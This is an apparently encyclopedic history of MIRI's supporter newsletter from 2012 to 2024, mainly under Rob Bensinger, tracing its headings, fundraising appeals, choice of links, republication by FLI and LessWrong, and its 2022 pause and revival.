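# The MIRI newsletter under Rob Bensinger, 2015 to 2022

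## MIRI and its newsletter before July 2015

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. For most of its history it has worked on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. It sends its supporters an e-mail newsletter and posts the issues on its blog. Rob Bensinger took over the newsletter in July 2015 and ran it until it stopped in July 2022. The newsletter was three years old when he started, and Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director from 2011 to 2015, had rebuilt it once.

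Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute on July 27, 2000, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its first stated purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to a tax form quoted in Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The founders used "Friendly" to mean safe and good for people. In 2005 the institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area, and from 2006 it ran the Singularity Summit, a conference on future technology. Singularity University acquired the conference in December 2012. As part of the deal, the institute agreed to change its name to reduce confusion between the two brands. It announced the new name on January 30, 2013.

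The institute changed its work along with its name. In April 2013 Muehlhauser said it would do less public outreach and more mathematics. MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) gave its core goal since early 2013 as helping to create a new research field devoted to the technical side of getting good outcomes from very capable AI. MIRI later began scaling back its alignment research in late 2020 and, as MIRI (2024) reported, turned to communications and governance research in 2023.

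The newsletter also often mentions LessWrong, the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum (IAFF) and AI Impacts. LessWrong is a discussion forum about reasoning and AI. Yudkowsky started it in February 2009, seeding it with his earlier blog posts, and many of MIRI's visiting fellows first heard of the institute there. The IAFF is a technical forum that MIRI opened early in 2015. AI Impacts is a project on AI forecasting and strategy. *Grants and fundraisers*, a series of MIRI blog posts from mid-2015, includes $49,310 for AI Impacts in MIRI's own grant income of $299,310.

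That money came from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, led by the physicist Max Tegmark. In early 2015 FLI invited applications for $6 million in AI research grants in a *Request for proposals* (2015), which the computer scientist Bill Hibbard forwarded to a mailing list. FLI also republished MIRI's newsletter on its site, and introduced Bensinger's *MIRI November Newsletter* (2015) as the work of "one of our partner organizations". Any link to one of the four in a MIRI newsletter therefore pointed to a related organization or a funder, so it is weak evidence of what the wider field was doing.

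### Long letters, 2012 and 2013

The institute sent out the first issue in July 2012 and posted it on its blog on August 6. Muehlhauser (2012) announced "our new monthly newsletter", which followed a series of monthly progress reports. The long issue opened with "Greetings from the Executive Director" and an appeal for the summer fundraiser, and listed eleven achievements since the strategic plan of August 2011. It also covered a new website and a new employee, and profiled a donor, Jesse Liptrap, a Berkeley bioinformatician who had found the institute through a LessWrong meetup and had become its treasurer. It ended with links to outside news.

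A section on how to get involved suggests whom the institute was writing for. Louie Helm, the director of development, asked readers to donate, volunteer, advise, intern, come as a visiting fellow or apply for a job. Donors came first on his list and got the most space in the issue. For researchers, the issue mentioned a $1,000 prize for the best paper on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with broad, human-like abilities) at a conference that year.

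The issue of December 2012 is a good specimen of the type, because it announced the institute's change of course. Muehlhauser addressed the "friends of the Singularity Institute" and told them that twelve years of movement-building had done their job. It was time, he wrote, to say "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research." The community of supporters was now large enough to contain qualified researchers, if the institute could afford to hire them, and he asked for money to do so. Below the letter, the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) had thirteen headed items. Several of them were small articles:

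- The sale of the Singularity Summit. Most of the proceeds went into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team", so the sale did not pay for daily operations.
- A week-long workshop in November at which Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff, Paul Christiano and Mihály Barasz worked on one problem. The participants put the result at the equivalent of one to three papers.
- The $1,000 prize, which went to Hibbard for a paper on avoiding unintended AI behaviors. Further down, the same issue welcomed him as a research associate.
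- A list of more than fifty pieces of original research from LessWrong, and an overhaul of over 120 pages of the LessWrong wiki.

Twelve of the thirteen items were about the institute's own staff, money, events, prizes and volunteers, or about projects close to it. The thirteenth, "News Items", linked to a CNET story about Cambridge academics assessing AI risk and a video of a walking robot. The July issue had included six outside links, but five were about robots and assistive devices. The sixth reported that Cambridge University was to launch a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). This was news about the institute's own subject, which received little coverage in 2012.

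The copies on MIRI's blog are not exact records of what subscribers received. John Maloney, who received the December issue, forwarded it to several mailing lists on December 18. The forwarded copy of the *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) lacks the "News Items" section that appears on the blog. It also lacks a warning that was later added to the blog above an item about a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala. They studied 257 predictions about AI, 95 of them about timelines, and found that forecasters tend to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead and that experts do no better than anyone else. According to the warning, which links to an explanation by AI Impacts, these findings "are based on a dataset error."

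Other changes are less helpful. The blog copy of the July 2012 issue uses the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which the institute adopted six months later. MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013) also uses the name, though it is dated three weeks before the announcement. The July copy gives a contact address at intelligence.org, a domain the institute began using only in February 2013, but still has "SI Media Director" and "a jury from SI". Apparently someone replaced the full name and missed the abbreviation.

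By May 2013 the new name was official and the newsletter had much more research in it. "Mostly, we've been busy publishing things," Muehlhauser wrote in the *MIRI May Newsletter*, under the usual heading "Greetings From the Executive Director". The first item reproduced the whole abstract of a 91-page report by Yudkowsky on the "intelligence explosion", the idea that a machine able to improve its own design could do so repeatedly and leave human ability far behind. Yudkowsky asked how much extra intelligence a given amount of thinking produces, and whether the system can use that gain to improve itself further or the process dies out. The next item quoted Muehlhauser's view of when human-level AI would arrive. He thought it unreasonable to be 70% confident either that it was less than 30 years away or that it was more than 100 years away.

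A later item set out MIRI's case in five theses by Yudkowsky. The theses were that a self-improving AI could become vastly capable; that high intelligence can go with almost any goal; that very different goals lead to similar intermediate aims, such as gaining resources; that human values are complex; and that getting even a part of them wrong could lose most of what people care about. Yudkowsky concluded that foundational research should start early because it takes a long time, and that a careful AI project would need some advantage over less careful competitors. A donor could learn all this from the newsletter without opening a link, which was no longer true a year later.

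Only one of the nine items under that month's letter was mainly about outside work, James Barrat's forthcoming book *Our Final Invention*. Muehlhauser and Michael Vassar, the institute's former president, gave two of the four endorsements printed with it. Another item covered an academic collection because MIRI's researchers and associates had written four of its twenty chapters. The issue closed with a request for volunteer advisors in logic, computer science and economics, and with a profile of Florian Blumm, who translated MIRI's texts into German.

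Muehlhauser signed the letters, but a colleague may well have drafted the items below them, which refer to him in the third person ("Muehlhauser himself has signed up").

### Lists under three headings, 2014 and 2015

The long form lasted through the autumn of 2013. The September issue still had whole paragraphs of interviews, and MIRI (2013) explained there that much of its research appeared directly on its blog. By the issue that MIRI (2014) dates February 17, 2014, Muehlhauser had cut the letter to a line or two and replaced the articles with bulleted links. He sorted the links under three headings: research updates, news updates, and other updates (in some months "other news"). He closed with a standing invitation to send questions or comments, signed "Best, Luke Muehlhauser".

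The newsletter's tone became more personal as its text got shorter. In the February issue, Muehlhauser recommended *Superintelligence*, a forthcoming book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, saying he had already read it three times. He also told readers that Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, took AI risks seriously and was far from the only person there who did.

The "Research updates" section covered more than papers. In March 2014, Muehlhauser (2014) used it for four new hires, the date of the next workshop, three posts on naturalized induction (how a reasoner should learn about a world that it is part of), and interviews with experts on nine subjects, including space colonization, safety-critical software and research tactics. Muehlhauser gave the interviews a lower priority in mid-2014 because he saw diminishing returns. Of the 80 conversations that MIRI had listed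 by July 2017, 75 dated from 2013 and 2014.

The new format covered more topics but explained them less. In the autumn of 2014 MIRI published a paper on corrigibility, the problem of designing an AI that does not resist its makers' attempts to correct it. MIRI gave the paper one line in the newsletter, which said only that it introduced a new research area called corrigibility. The newsletter had given several paragraphs to Yudkowsky's report of the year before.

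Several stored copies of issues from this period keep a heading but omit the list under it, so an empty heading in one of these copies does not mean that MIRI had a quiet month. In one copy of *MIRI's September Newsletter* (2014), "News updates" comes directly after Muehlhauser's thanks to donors. MIRI's blog listing, which shows the opening of the same issue, has "Research updates" at that point.

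The December 2014 issue, for example, opened with an appeal for donations, which other donors would match until January 10, up to a total of $100,000. All three headings followed, but only the last item survives in both copies of Muehlhauser's *December newsletter*. In it, the Centre for Effective Altruism, part of a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, offered $1,000 to anyone who introduced it to a person it then hired.

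The institute made appeals of this kind throughout the period. It offered to match up to $150,000 in donations in the summer of 2012, $115,000 that winter and $200,000 the following summer (Muehlhauser, 2013). In the September 2014 issue it thanked more than 100 donors for giving a total of over $400,000, and in the *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015) Muehlhauser thanked more than 80 for completing the winter drive. The institute repeatedly told newsletter readers that a gift now would "double your impact", which was probably an overstatement. When MIRI announced in mid-2015 that it would try another kind of fundraiser, it acknowledged that most of its large donors were happy to give whether or not small donors met the match.

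The April 2014 issue is among the better preserved for comparing how much space the newsletter gave to MIRI and to others. *MIRI's April 2014 Newsletter* (2014) had five items under news updates, all about MIRI: three vacancies, workshop places, a fundraising review and two press interviews, one of which Muehlhauser complained had been spoiled by the interviewer's editing. The four items under other updates were a magazine poll in which readers could vote for Bostrom, two conferences on effective altruism, and a philosophy post at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), "our frequent collaborators". The issue also listed MIRI's research, so outside news made up about a third of it at most, and nearly all of that news concerned MIRI's friends.

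In the research list of March 2015, which survives, Muehlhauser announced updated research pages, an annotated bibliography for MIRI's new technical agenda and eight analyses, most of them from AI Impacts. Three of the eight looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology, with penicillin and nuclear weapons as cases, to judge whether AI might advance as abruptly. He also offered a separate mailing list that sent one e-mail for each new technical paper "and nothing else". Specialists could now follow the research without the newsletter, so the newsletter was more clearly for supporters.

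By then there was also more news from outside MIRI. In January 2015 Muehlhauser covered a hundred-year Stanford program on the social effects of AI, for which Eric Horvitz had provided the first funding. The *February 2015 Newsletter* (2015) reported an open letter from leading AI scientists in favor of research on "robust and beneficial AI", and Elon Musk's $10 million for such work, which FLI was to distribute. The *April 2015 newsletter* (2015) listed vacancies at CSER and FHI and a new page on FLI's site. News of a small set of institutions with money and jobs to offer had replaced the 2012 items about robots.

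Muehlhauser still described these institutions in relation to MIRI, noting that two of Stanford's eighteen suggested research areas matched MIRI's focus and that the open letter cited several MIRI papers. The outside items in these three issues were about funding, jobs, a letter, a website and a book review, and none pointed to a technical paper by researchers elsewhere.

### The change of hands

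Muehlhauser revived the signed letter in the *June 2015 Newsletter* (2015) to say goodbye. He told the "friends of MIRI" that he was leaving for a research position at GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and that Nate Soares would succeed him as executive director on June 1 with the board's unanimous support. He had announced the move on the blog on May 6, explaining that he had been reluctant to give up research for management in 2011 and now wanted to return to research. In May 2012, GiveWell's Holden Karnofsky had published a long post on LessWrong about why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute to donors.

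Soares was working at Google when he attended his first MIRI workshop in December 2013, and had since written a dozen papers, half of them as primary author. He made growing the research team one of his top priorities. Muehlhauser had written the newsletter as executive director, but Soares did not take over that part of the job. The newsletter kept its usual three headings below the farewell letter, and the last section included a TED talk by Bostrom and a conference at which Musk was to speak. A month later, Bensinger signed the *July 2015 Newsletter* (2015) as MIRI's outreach coordinator.

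## July 2015 to January 2018: research updates, general updates, and news and links

Bensinger sent his first issue on July 5, 2015. In a four-sentence greeting, he gave his name and title, promised to keep readers up to date on the institute's activities and on "relevant news items", and asked for feedback by e-mail.

Rob Bensinger had worked at MIRI since 2013. According to his MIRI staff page, his job in communications was to help pass on background information and updates about the institute's research and strategy, and he was interested in value theory and the relationship between philosophy and psychology. So he was not one of the mathematicians whose papers he listed. He had some practice, since MIRI credits him with at least two blog posts from before July 2015. In one he announced a 67-page report by Katja Grace on the 1975 Asilomar conference, which scientists held because of the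 possible dangers of recombinant DNA.

Bensinger kept Muehlhauser's three bulleted lists in the same order. He left the name "Research updates" unchanged, but renamed "News updates" to "General updates" and "Other updates" to "News and links". The old names had not made clear which list covered MIRI's news and which covered everyone else's. He also kept the personal tone. In November 2015 he wrote in the first person about a list of excerpts he had compiled from essays on thinking machines. He signed off with "Best" and his e-mail address, as a member of staff, whereas Muehlhauser had signed as executive director.

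The July issue had eight general updates, three of them about grants from FLI. MIRI's grant of $250,000 over three years was to fund three workshops and several researcher-years of work. Owain Evans of FHI received $227,212 to develop algorithms that infer people's preferences from their behavior, even when they behave irrationally. Jessica Taylor, a new MIRI hire, was to work with him. The third grant, of $36,750, went to Ramana Kumar of Cambridge and MIRI's Benja Fallenstein, who were studying how proof-checking software can reason about itself. Two more updates reported that Stuart Russell had become a research advisor to MIRI and had sat on a panel with Soares. Bensinger explained that Russell was co-author of the standard AI textbook and that the panel's host was one of the world's leading think tanks. Computer scientists would hardly have needed to be told about the textbook, so he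 was probably writing for donors.

Much of this was already on the institute's blog, where MIRI had announced the grants and advertised for an office manager in the preceding weeks. The sums are the same and the wording is similar, though "a few person-years" on the blog became "several researcher-years" in the newsletter. Bensinger probably compiled the section by condensing recent posts.

### What went under each heading

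When there were new papers, they usually came first under "Research updates". The December 2015 issue, which FLI copied as *MIRI's December Newsletter Is Live*, listed two. One formalized the thesis about similar intermediate aims from Yudkowsky's 2013 list. The other proposed "quantilizers", AI systems that choose at random from among the better options instead of always taking the one they rate highest. Bensinger gave the papers' titles and named the workshop that had accepted them, but did not explain either idea.

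He gave readers even less help with IAFF posts and AI Impacts pages, listing only their titles. The January 2016 issue, which FLI reprinted under a message from a donor (McCaleb and Bensinger, 2016, *Why MIRI Matters, and Other MIRI News*), listed five IAFF posts in a row, including "Existence of Distributions That Are Expectation-Reflective and Know It". A supporter without training in logic could learn little from such a list except that MIRI was busy.

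The research list also included staff news. In September 2017 Bensinger reported there that Ryan Carey was leaving MIRI to work with Evans at FHI. The same list opened with Carey's paper "Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework", a response to work by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues on when a robot will let people switch it off. In December 2017 Bensinger announced the first members of a new engineering team. One was Jesse Liptrap, evidently the donor the institute had profiled in its first newsletter five years earlier (FLI has a copy).

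Donors could see what had happened to their money under "General updates." Bensinger reported that 176 people had given $351,411 in the winter of 2015–16, and in the January 2017 issue he reported that an informal drive had raised about $450,000. In December 2017 he announced a three-year grant of $3.75 million from the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder that grew out of GiveWell. In the next item he said that the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation would match $11,371 in donations because they had been made on Facebook before an 85-second cutoff. The list also covered talks, conferences, press coverage and office moves.

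He used "News and links" for other people's work, interviews, vacancies and calls for grant applications or papers. The main change from Muehlhauser's last issues was that Bensinger included technical work from outside MIRI. In November 2015 he linked to a piece by Paul Christiano on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers someone's goals from their behavior. Two months later he listed an FHI paper on learning the preferences of "ignorant, inconsistent agents". By July 2017, according to FLI's copy, five of the six links led to technical work, and four of those were to work from DeepMind, OpenAI or both, or to general advances in deep learning. One was an OpenAI piece titled "Corrigibility", the problem to which MIRI had given a single line in 2014.

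Bensinger rarely commented on a link, and when he did, he usually added only an adjective. He called a New York Times piece on safety research "a solid article" and, in FLI's *MIRI August 2016 Newsletter* (2016), described regulators' argument for introducing self-driving cars quickly as "a promising development". More often he directed readers to a specific moment in a recording. In March 2016 MIRI sent them to the tenth minute of one video, where the deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton voices concern about smarter-than-human AI, and to 21:09 in a panel at Davos, where the speakers turn to superintelligence. Readers who followed these directions heard the part that mattered to MIRI but could easily miss how little of the discussion it took up.

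But he did include hostile views. In February 2017 he quoted a World Economic Forum report that took the possibility of superintelligence seriously. The next item began "On the other hand" and quoted JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US Department of Defense, calling talk of existential threats from AI "at best uninformed". FLI's copy has both items, and Bensinger added no rebuttal.

Bensinger did not always put similar items in the same list. In July 2015 he announced a new research advisor, Russell, under "General updates", but in February 2017 he announced another, DeepMind's Jan Leike, under "Research updates". MIRI's *November 2017 Newsletter* (2017) lists DeepMind's new Go program under "General updates", but two months later its successor was under "News and links". He seems to have sorted items mostly by whether MIRI had taken part. In three successive January issues he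 linked to reports by Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of FLI, on that winter's NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In 2016 and 2017 he attached her reports to the news that MIRI had attended, so they went under "General updates". In 2018 he did not mention attendance and put her report under "News and links".

### The January 2018 issue

The January 2018 issue was the last with three headings. Like four of the eight issues before it, it opened with a lead item, a paragraph placed above the headings. In it, MIRI called its 2017 fundraiser "a huge success", with 341 donors giving a total of $2.5 million. In December, Bensinger had told readers that $850,000 would probably be enough for MIRI to double its research team over two years and still have a year and a half of funds in hand. He now named some of the largest donors, including Vitalik Buterin, who invented the cryptocurrency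 platform Ethereum, as well as two bitcoin investors and three poker players.

Three research items followed:

- The first AI Alignment Prize. Bensinger wrote that the winners "include" three people, and gave five titles. Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher, had won for a taxonomy of the ways in which a measure stops tracking what one cares about once one optimizes for it. The other four titles were IAFF posts by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Mennen. The word "include" implies that there were more winners, so he seems to have picked the ones closest to MIRI.
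- Two new pages from AI Impacts, on when hardware might reach human level and on what difference extra hardware would make. He gave only the titles.
- A vacancy at MIRI for an "ML Living Library". He explained this one, since nobody could have guessed that it meant a specialist who keeps up with machine learning.

All three general items concerned MIRI's reputation. Yudkowsky had replied to François Chollet on the intelligence explosion, and Bensinger gave the reply's title but not Chollet's argument. Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy, whom he introduced as counterterrorism experts, had profiled Yudkowsky in *Warnings*, a book about people who foresee catastrophes. Several writers had recommended MIRI to donors, among them Zvi Mowshowitz and two staff members of the Open Philanthropy Project, which had awarded MIRI its largest recent grant. This was the most self-regarding part of the issue,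 and Bensinger included no criticism alongside it.

The six items under "News and links" were more varied. He began with AlphaZero, DeepMind's generalization of its Go program, and explained in a full sentence that it had quickly reached superhuman strength at chess and shogi. The second item, also from DeepMind, was "Specifying AI Safety Problems in Simple Environments". It was much closer to MIRI's subject than AlphaZero was, but he gave only the title, perhaps because he thought the title was clear enough.

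The third item was Krakovna's report on NIPS, the only item in the issue quoted at any length. She had the sense that near-term AI safety was "now mainstream" and that long-term safety was "slowly going mainstream". Bensinger then skipped to a later remark about how much good long-term material the conference had offered. He had a practical reason to quote the report, since readers couldn't learn what it said from a bare link. But the passage he chose was also welcome news for people who had just given $2.5 million to long-term safety.

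One of the remaining items linked to an interview with the forecasting researcher Phil Tetlock and a piece on the skills effective altruism most lacked, both from the careers organization 80,000 Hours. Another linked to Seth Baum's survey of projects to build AGI and a Foresight Institute report on timeframes and policy. Bensinger didn't include Baum's count of projects or the report's dates. The last item was FLI's call for a second round of safety grants, with a deadline of February 18.

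Apart from the quotation, Bensinger gave the names, dates and job descriptions a reader needs to decide whether to click or apply, and almost no findings.

MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) opens differently. Before any news, Bensinger printed about 130 words from Yudkowsky's essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence". Yudkowsky argues that nobody can tell how many more insights researchers need to reach AGI, and that the number will be just as unclear after the next breakthrough. He concludes that people will probably stay as uncertain as they are now "until very near the end", and that they can either act despite the uncertainty or wait and act too late. The excerpt gave readers the reasoning itself, as Muehlhauser's long letters of 2012 and 2013 had, so they could dispute it without opening the link.

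The rest of that issue was ordinary, with two research items, four general ones and five links. Bensinger reported $100,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and its backer Jaan Tallinn, and a pledge of $55,000 from the company PokerStars. He gave a real summary of one link, a paper in which researchers at OpenAI and Oxford built a learning algorithm that takes account of how its own choices will change what other agents do. In some simple settings, this led the agents to cooperate. He covered Hillary Clinton's and Vladimir Putin's worries about AI in a single sentence. He may have explained the paper in more detail because cooperation between agents was close to MIRI's own work on decision theory.

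### Copies on FLI's site

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) began republishing the newsletter on October 12, 2015, with *MIRI News* (Future of Life Institute, 2015), which gave highlights from the September issue. FLI listed the author as "admin", so readers could not tell who "I" was in the phrase "Nate Soares and I". Three days later, FLI posted highlights from the October issue and named Bensinger as the author (*MIRI News*, Bensinger, 2015).

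The October highlights differ a good deal from MIRI's own newsletter. The general updates in MIRI's *October 2015 Newsletter* (2015) covered a seminar at Berkeley, a page of introductory posts, and new tax advantages for German, Swiss and Dutch donors. Of these, FLI's version included only the introductory page. The research list on MIRI's blog began with "Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test" (MIRI) and gave only the title, while FLI's version spent several sentences on what is apparently the same work. Logical uncertainty is the problem of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. The researchers asked whether a program that assigns such probabilities would eventually give good answers if it ran forever.

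From November 2015 FLI normally ran the whole text. Its introductions credited the November and January issues to Bensinger. A copy from August 2016 ends by referring readers to the original on MIRI's website, and the July 2017 copy begins that way. In January 2016 FLI also helped MIRI, one of its grantees, seek donations by printing a message from Jed McCaleb, an entrepreneur who had made MIRI a large gift in 2013. McCaleb argued that a nonprofit's research would be safer and more neutral because it did not have to earn a profit, and asked readers to consider giving.

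FLI's last copy is *MIRI's February 2018 Newsletter* (Bensinger, 2018), posted on February 27, 2018. Between September 2015 and that date, FLI carried 26 of 30 monthly issues. FLI's list of Bensinger's items has no entry for January, February, August, September or October 2017, but FLI did post the February issue, so a gap in the list doesn't prove that a copy never existed. For August and September, FLI's general list also has no newsletter after July 26. MIRI published an issue in each of the missing months. Its own list confirms this for August to October, and its author archive credits those three issues to Bensinger. Anyone who relies on FLI's copies will therefore miss the October 2017 issue with Yudkowsky's argument. FLI's copy of the December 2017 issue stops after the general updates and omits "News and links".

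## February 2018 to 2026: merged updates, the stop in 2022 and the revival

In February 2018 Bensinger merged MIRI's research and its other news into one list, "Updates", and kept "News and links" below it. In that month's "News and links", he linked to a paper on how a system's ordinary error rate relates to its vulnerability to small, deliberate changes to its input. He also linked to two LessWrong posts about AI risk, a prize for ideas on avoiding a careless race to build AI, and vacancies at the Open Philanthropy Project.

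### From "Updates" to "MIRI updates"

The merged list mixed research with other news. In the June 2018 issue, the fifth in this form, Bensinger followed "Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)" with news of a safety retreat for MIT students and alumni. He also replaced "New at IAFF", his 2017 label for forum posts, with "New research write-ups and discussions", so readers had to follow the links to learn where the work had appeared.

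Much of the news appeared above the list, which had the heading "Other updates" in MIRI's *December 2018 Newsletter* (2018). In that issue's lead items, Bensinger introduced James Payor, a new researcher with a silver medal from the International Olympiad in Informatics, and announced the first print edition of *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, Yudkowsky's collected essays. He also reported that the fundraiser was more than halfway to its first target, with $136,000 in matching money still available.

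On MIRI's blog, three of the six issues from the first half of 2019 open with a lead item. Five of the six from the second half of 2020 do, and three of those five lead with work by Scott Garrabrant. A reader with little time could therefore learn from the first paragraph which research Bensinger thought most important that month, but seldom what the researchers had found.

The February 2020 issue shows how mixed "Updates" had become. Of the eight items listed there, two were MIRI's own: a review of the 2019 fundraiser, which had raised $601,120 from more than 250 donors, and a clarification by its researcher Evan Hubinger. Two more involved MIRI but were not its work. The logician Arthur Milchior described his experience of a workshop and of MIRI's application process, and Yudkowsky discussed the concept of AGI with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning. The other four, all from outside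 MIRI, were Rohin Shah's review of two years of alignment research, a paper on publishing AI research, an essay by Anna Salamon of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), and Scott Alexander's review of a book by Stuart Russell.

Bensinger gave the paper on publishing far more space than any other item in the list. In it, Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers against borrowing the habits of computer security. A software flaw usually has a patch that engineers can write within weeks and distribute automatically, so disclosing the flaw helps the defenders. Some technologies have no easy fix. Their example was research on a new virus, for which there may never be a vaccine. The argument applied to MIRI, which had decided in November 2018 not to publish new results by default, but Bensinger quoted the passage without mentioning the connection.

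The same issue had a section called "Links from the research team", in which MIRI's researchers commented anonymously on six posts by Stuart Armstrong, Matthew Barnett and John Wentworth. The comments included opinions, which Bensinger seldom gave readers. One researcher doubted that Armstrong's new example against causal decision theory, the view that one should choose an act by the effects it would cause, added much to older ones. A researcher, perhaps the same one, was "not yet convinced" by Wentworth's attempt to represent agents without assuming a basic "agent" type, but found it exciting that someone had tried. The comments are useful evidence of what people at MIRI thought at the time, though they can't be attributed to individuals.

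By August 2020 the first heading was "MIRI updates", with "News and links" below it. The new name made clear whose news the list contained, which "Updates" had left open in February. Hubinger's "Learning the Prior and Generalization" appeared in the first list and Paul Christiano's "Learning the Prior" in the second. Readers interested in the exchange had to look in both lists, but could see at once which piece was by MIRI's researcher.

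Bensinger still seems to have used "MIRI updates" for work about MIRI as well as work by it. The August list also had Rafael Harth's explanation of a paper by Hubinger and others, and Issa Rice's review of the debate over MIRI's research focus. Bensinger introduced neither man as a member of staff. He did move people to another heading when they changed jobs. Buck Shlegeris appeared under "MIRI updates" in August 2020 as a "MIRI researcher", but in an issue from early 2022, MIRI listed him under "News and links" as a member of Redwood Research, another alignment organization.

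### How many issues Bensinger sent

MIRI's newsletter archive lists six issues per page, newest first. In one stored copy, page 5 covers July to December 2020 and page 15 covers July to December 2015, the first six issues under Bensinger. Pages 5 to 15 therefore hold 66 issues for a period of 66 months. Page 8 covers January to June 2019, which also fits a rate of one issue a month.

A second copy of the archive, stored at another time, gives the same result. It lists one issue for each month from May to October 2019 and, exactly 24 places further back, one for each month from May to October 2017. A missed month would go unnoticed only if Bensinger had made up for it with an extra issue nearby. He almost certainly sent one issue for every month until the end of 2020.

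The issue dates are less certain after that. Bensinger's author archive has the openings of six consecutive issues from 2021, but not their dates. In the first, Bensinger announced Garrabrant's mathematical framework, "finite factored sets", and called it one of MIRI's largest results. Garrabrant presented it in May 2021. In the last, Bensinger announced the upcoming Giving Tuesday, a day of charitable donations that fell on November 30. He skipped one month in between if that issue was November's, and none if it was October's.

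The issue from early 2022 mentions an example for MIRI's Visible Thoughts Project, which was offering a $1.2 million bounty. MIRI added the example to the project's announcement on January 19, so the issue dates from late January or February. Bensinger then announced the end of the "Late 2021 MIRI Conversations", a series of edited discussions about AI, and opened a LessWrong thread on them on February 28. His author archive lists three more transcripts after the announcement, and the next entry is the July 2022 newsletter, so he published no newsletter from March through June.

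| Period | Issues | Months missed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2015 to December 2020 | 66 | None |
| 2021 | 6 to 12 | Possibly one between May and November; the other months are uncertain |
| January and February 2022 | 1 or 2 | At most one |
| March to June 2022 | 0 | All four |
| July 2022 | 1 | None |

This makes between 74 and 81 issues in seven years. The only long gap came just before the end.

### The last issue and the pause

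The last issue before the pause appeared on July 30, 2022. Donors had read the newsletter for seven years to see what their money had paid for, and Bensinger led this issue with three "major new posts" from MIRI, starting with Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities". According to MIRI's (2022) summary, the post lists reasons to expect AGI to cause an existential catastrophe and reasons Yudkowsky thought researchers, including MIRI's, were failing to prevent one.

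No newsletter followed for more than twenty months. Bensinger stayed at MIRI and published ten posts on LessWrong, alone or with others, between August 2022 and the newsletter's return. One of the most popular, "The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin", got a score of 189 from readers' votes in April 2023. On MIRI's blog, he posted a transcript of Yudkowsky's appearance on *Bankless*, a cryptocurrency show.

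The newsletter returned on April 12, 2024, with a new writer, Harlan Stewart, who had taught mathematics and programming and worked as a researcher at AI Impacts. He was to lead it "alongside Rob Bensinger". Stewart (2024), in *April 2024 Newsletter*, called the gap "a hiatus since July 2022" and gave no reason for it. He also explained MIRI's change of strategy, without connecting it to the hiatus. MIRI's leaders had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments might agree to stop the development of the most advanced AI for a very long time.

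### The newsletter under Harlan Stewart

Stewart's first issue mostly summarized what readers had missed. Malo Bourgon had replaced Soares as chief executive, and Soares had become president. A new team for the technical side of AI regulation had two members and hoped to have five to eight by the end of the year. MIRI was also considering its first fundraiser since 2019.

He gave a good deal of space to publicity. An opinion piece by Yudkowsky had been the most viewed page on *TIME*'s website for a week and had led to questions at a White House briefing. Bourgon had been one of sixteen guests at a Senate forum, where Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, began by asking each guest how likely an AI doomsday was. Page views and invitations show how much attention MIRI was getting, but they are poor evidence that it had persuaded anyone.

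By June 2024 the heading "MIRI updates" was back, but its contents had changed almost completely. MIRI had ten items that month, none of them a technical result in alignment. Stewart covered MIRI's communications strategy, comments to a US standards agency, a new member of the operations staff, the end of an OpenAI safety team, a summit in Seoul and a California bill on AI safety. He wrote at least a sentence on each, so readers could follow the news without clicking, as they could with Muehlhauser's long issues of 2012 and 2013.

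In one item, MIRI announced that its Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month. This ended the research at MIRI that had filled the old newsletter. Soares and Yudkowsky had set the team up, but with AI advancing quickly, they had come to doubt that this kind of work would produce significant results in time. MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a new focus, or hosting it as an independent group with its own funding, but decided against both.

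Stewart also corrected himself in public. He put a dated note at the top of the May issue about his claim, based on a *Politico* article, that some leading AI companies were apparently not honoring their voluntary safety agreements (MIRI has the opening). In a July 15 note at the top of MIRI's *July 2024 Newsletter* (2024), he explained that he had removed an interview with Yudkowsky because it was a year old. These notes are more useful to a historian than the unmarked change of name in the copy of the July 2012 issue because they give the date and the reason.

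Stewart wrote the four issues from April to July 2024. Another followed in September, and in December Bensinger posted an end-of-year update on LessWrong.

### Copies on LessWrong

MIRI's staff also cross-posted the revived newsletter to LessWrong. The April 2024 issue was there within days, when a user called Gyrodiot tagged it *Newsletters*. It is the earliest confirmed cross-post in the surviving listings.

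There is no sign that Bensinger did the same before the pause. His LessWrong posts from December 2021 onward include neither of the known 2022 issues. There is very little evidence for earlier years. GreaterWrong, another site for reading LessWrong, has a list of posts from June 20 to July 1, 2018 that includes the twelfth issue of Rohin Shah's *Alignment Newsletter* and a post by Bensinger about donation advice, but not MIRI's newsletter. The list covers only twelve days, so it doesn't rule out copies at other times between 2015 and 2021.

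Stewart, who posts on the forum as Harlan, published *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* there on June 14 (Harlan, 2024). It got 74 points and 20 comments, ranking third by points and second by comments among the twelve posts dated that day. This was a good result for a list of news, but Wentworth's essay on how his views differed from Yudkowsky's, posted four days earlier, got 279 points and 107 comments.

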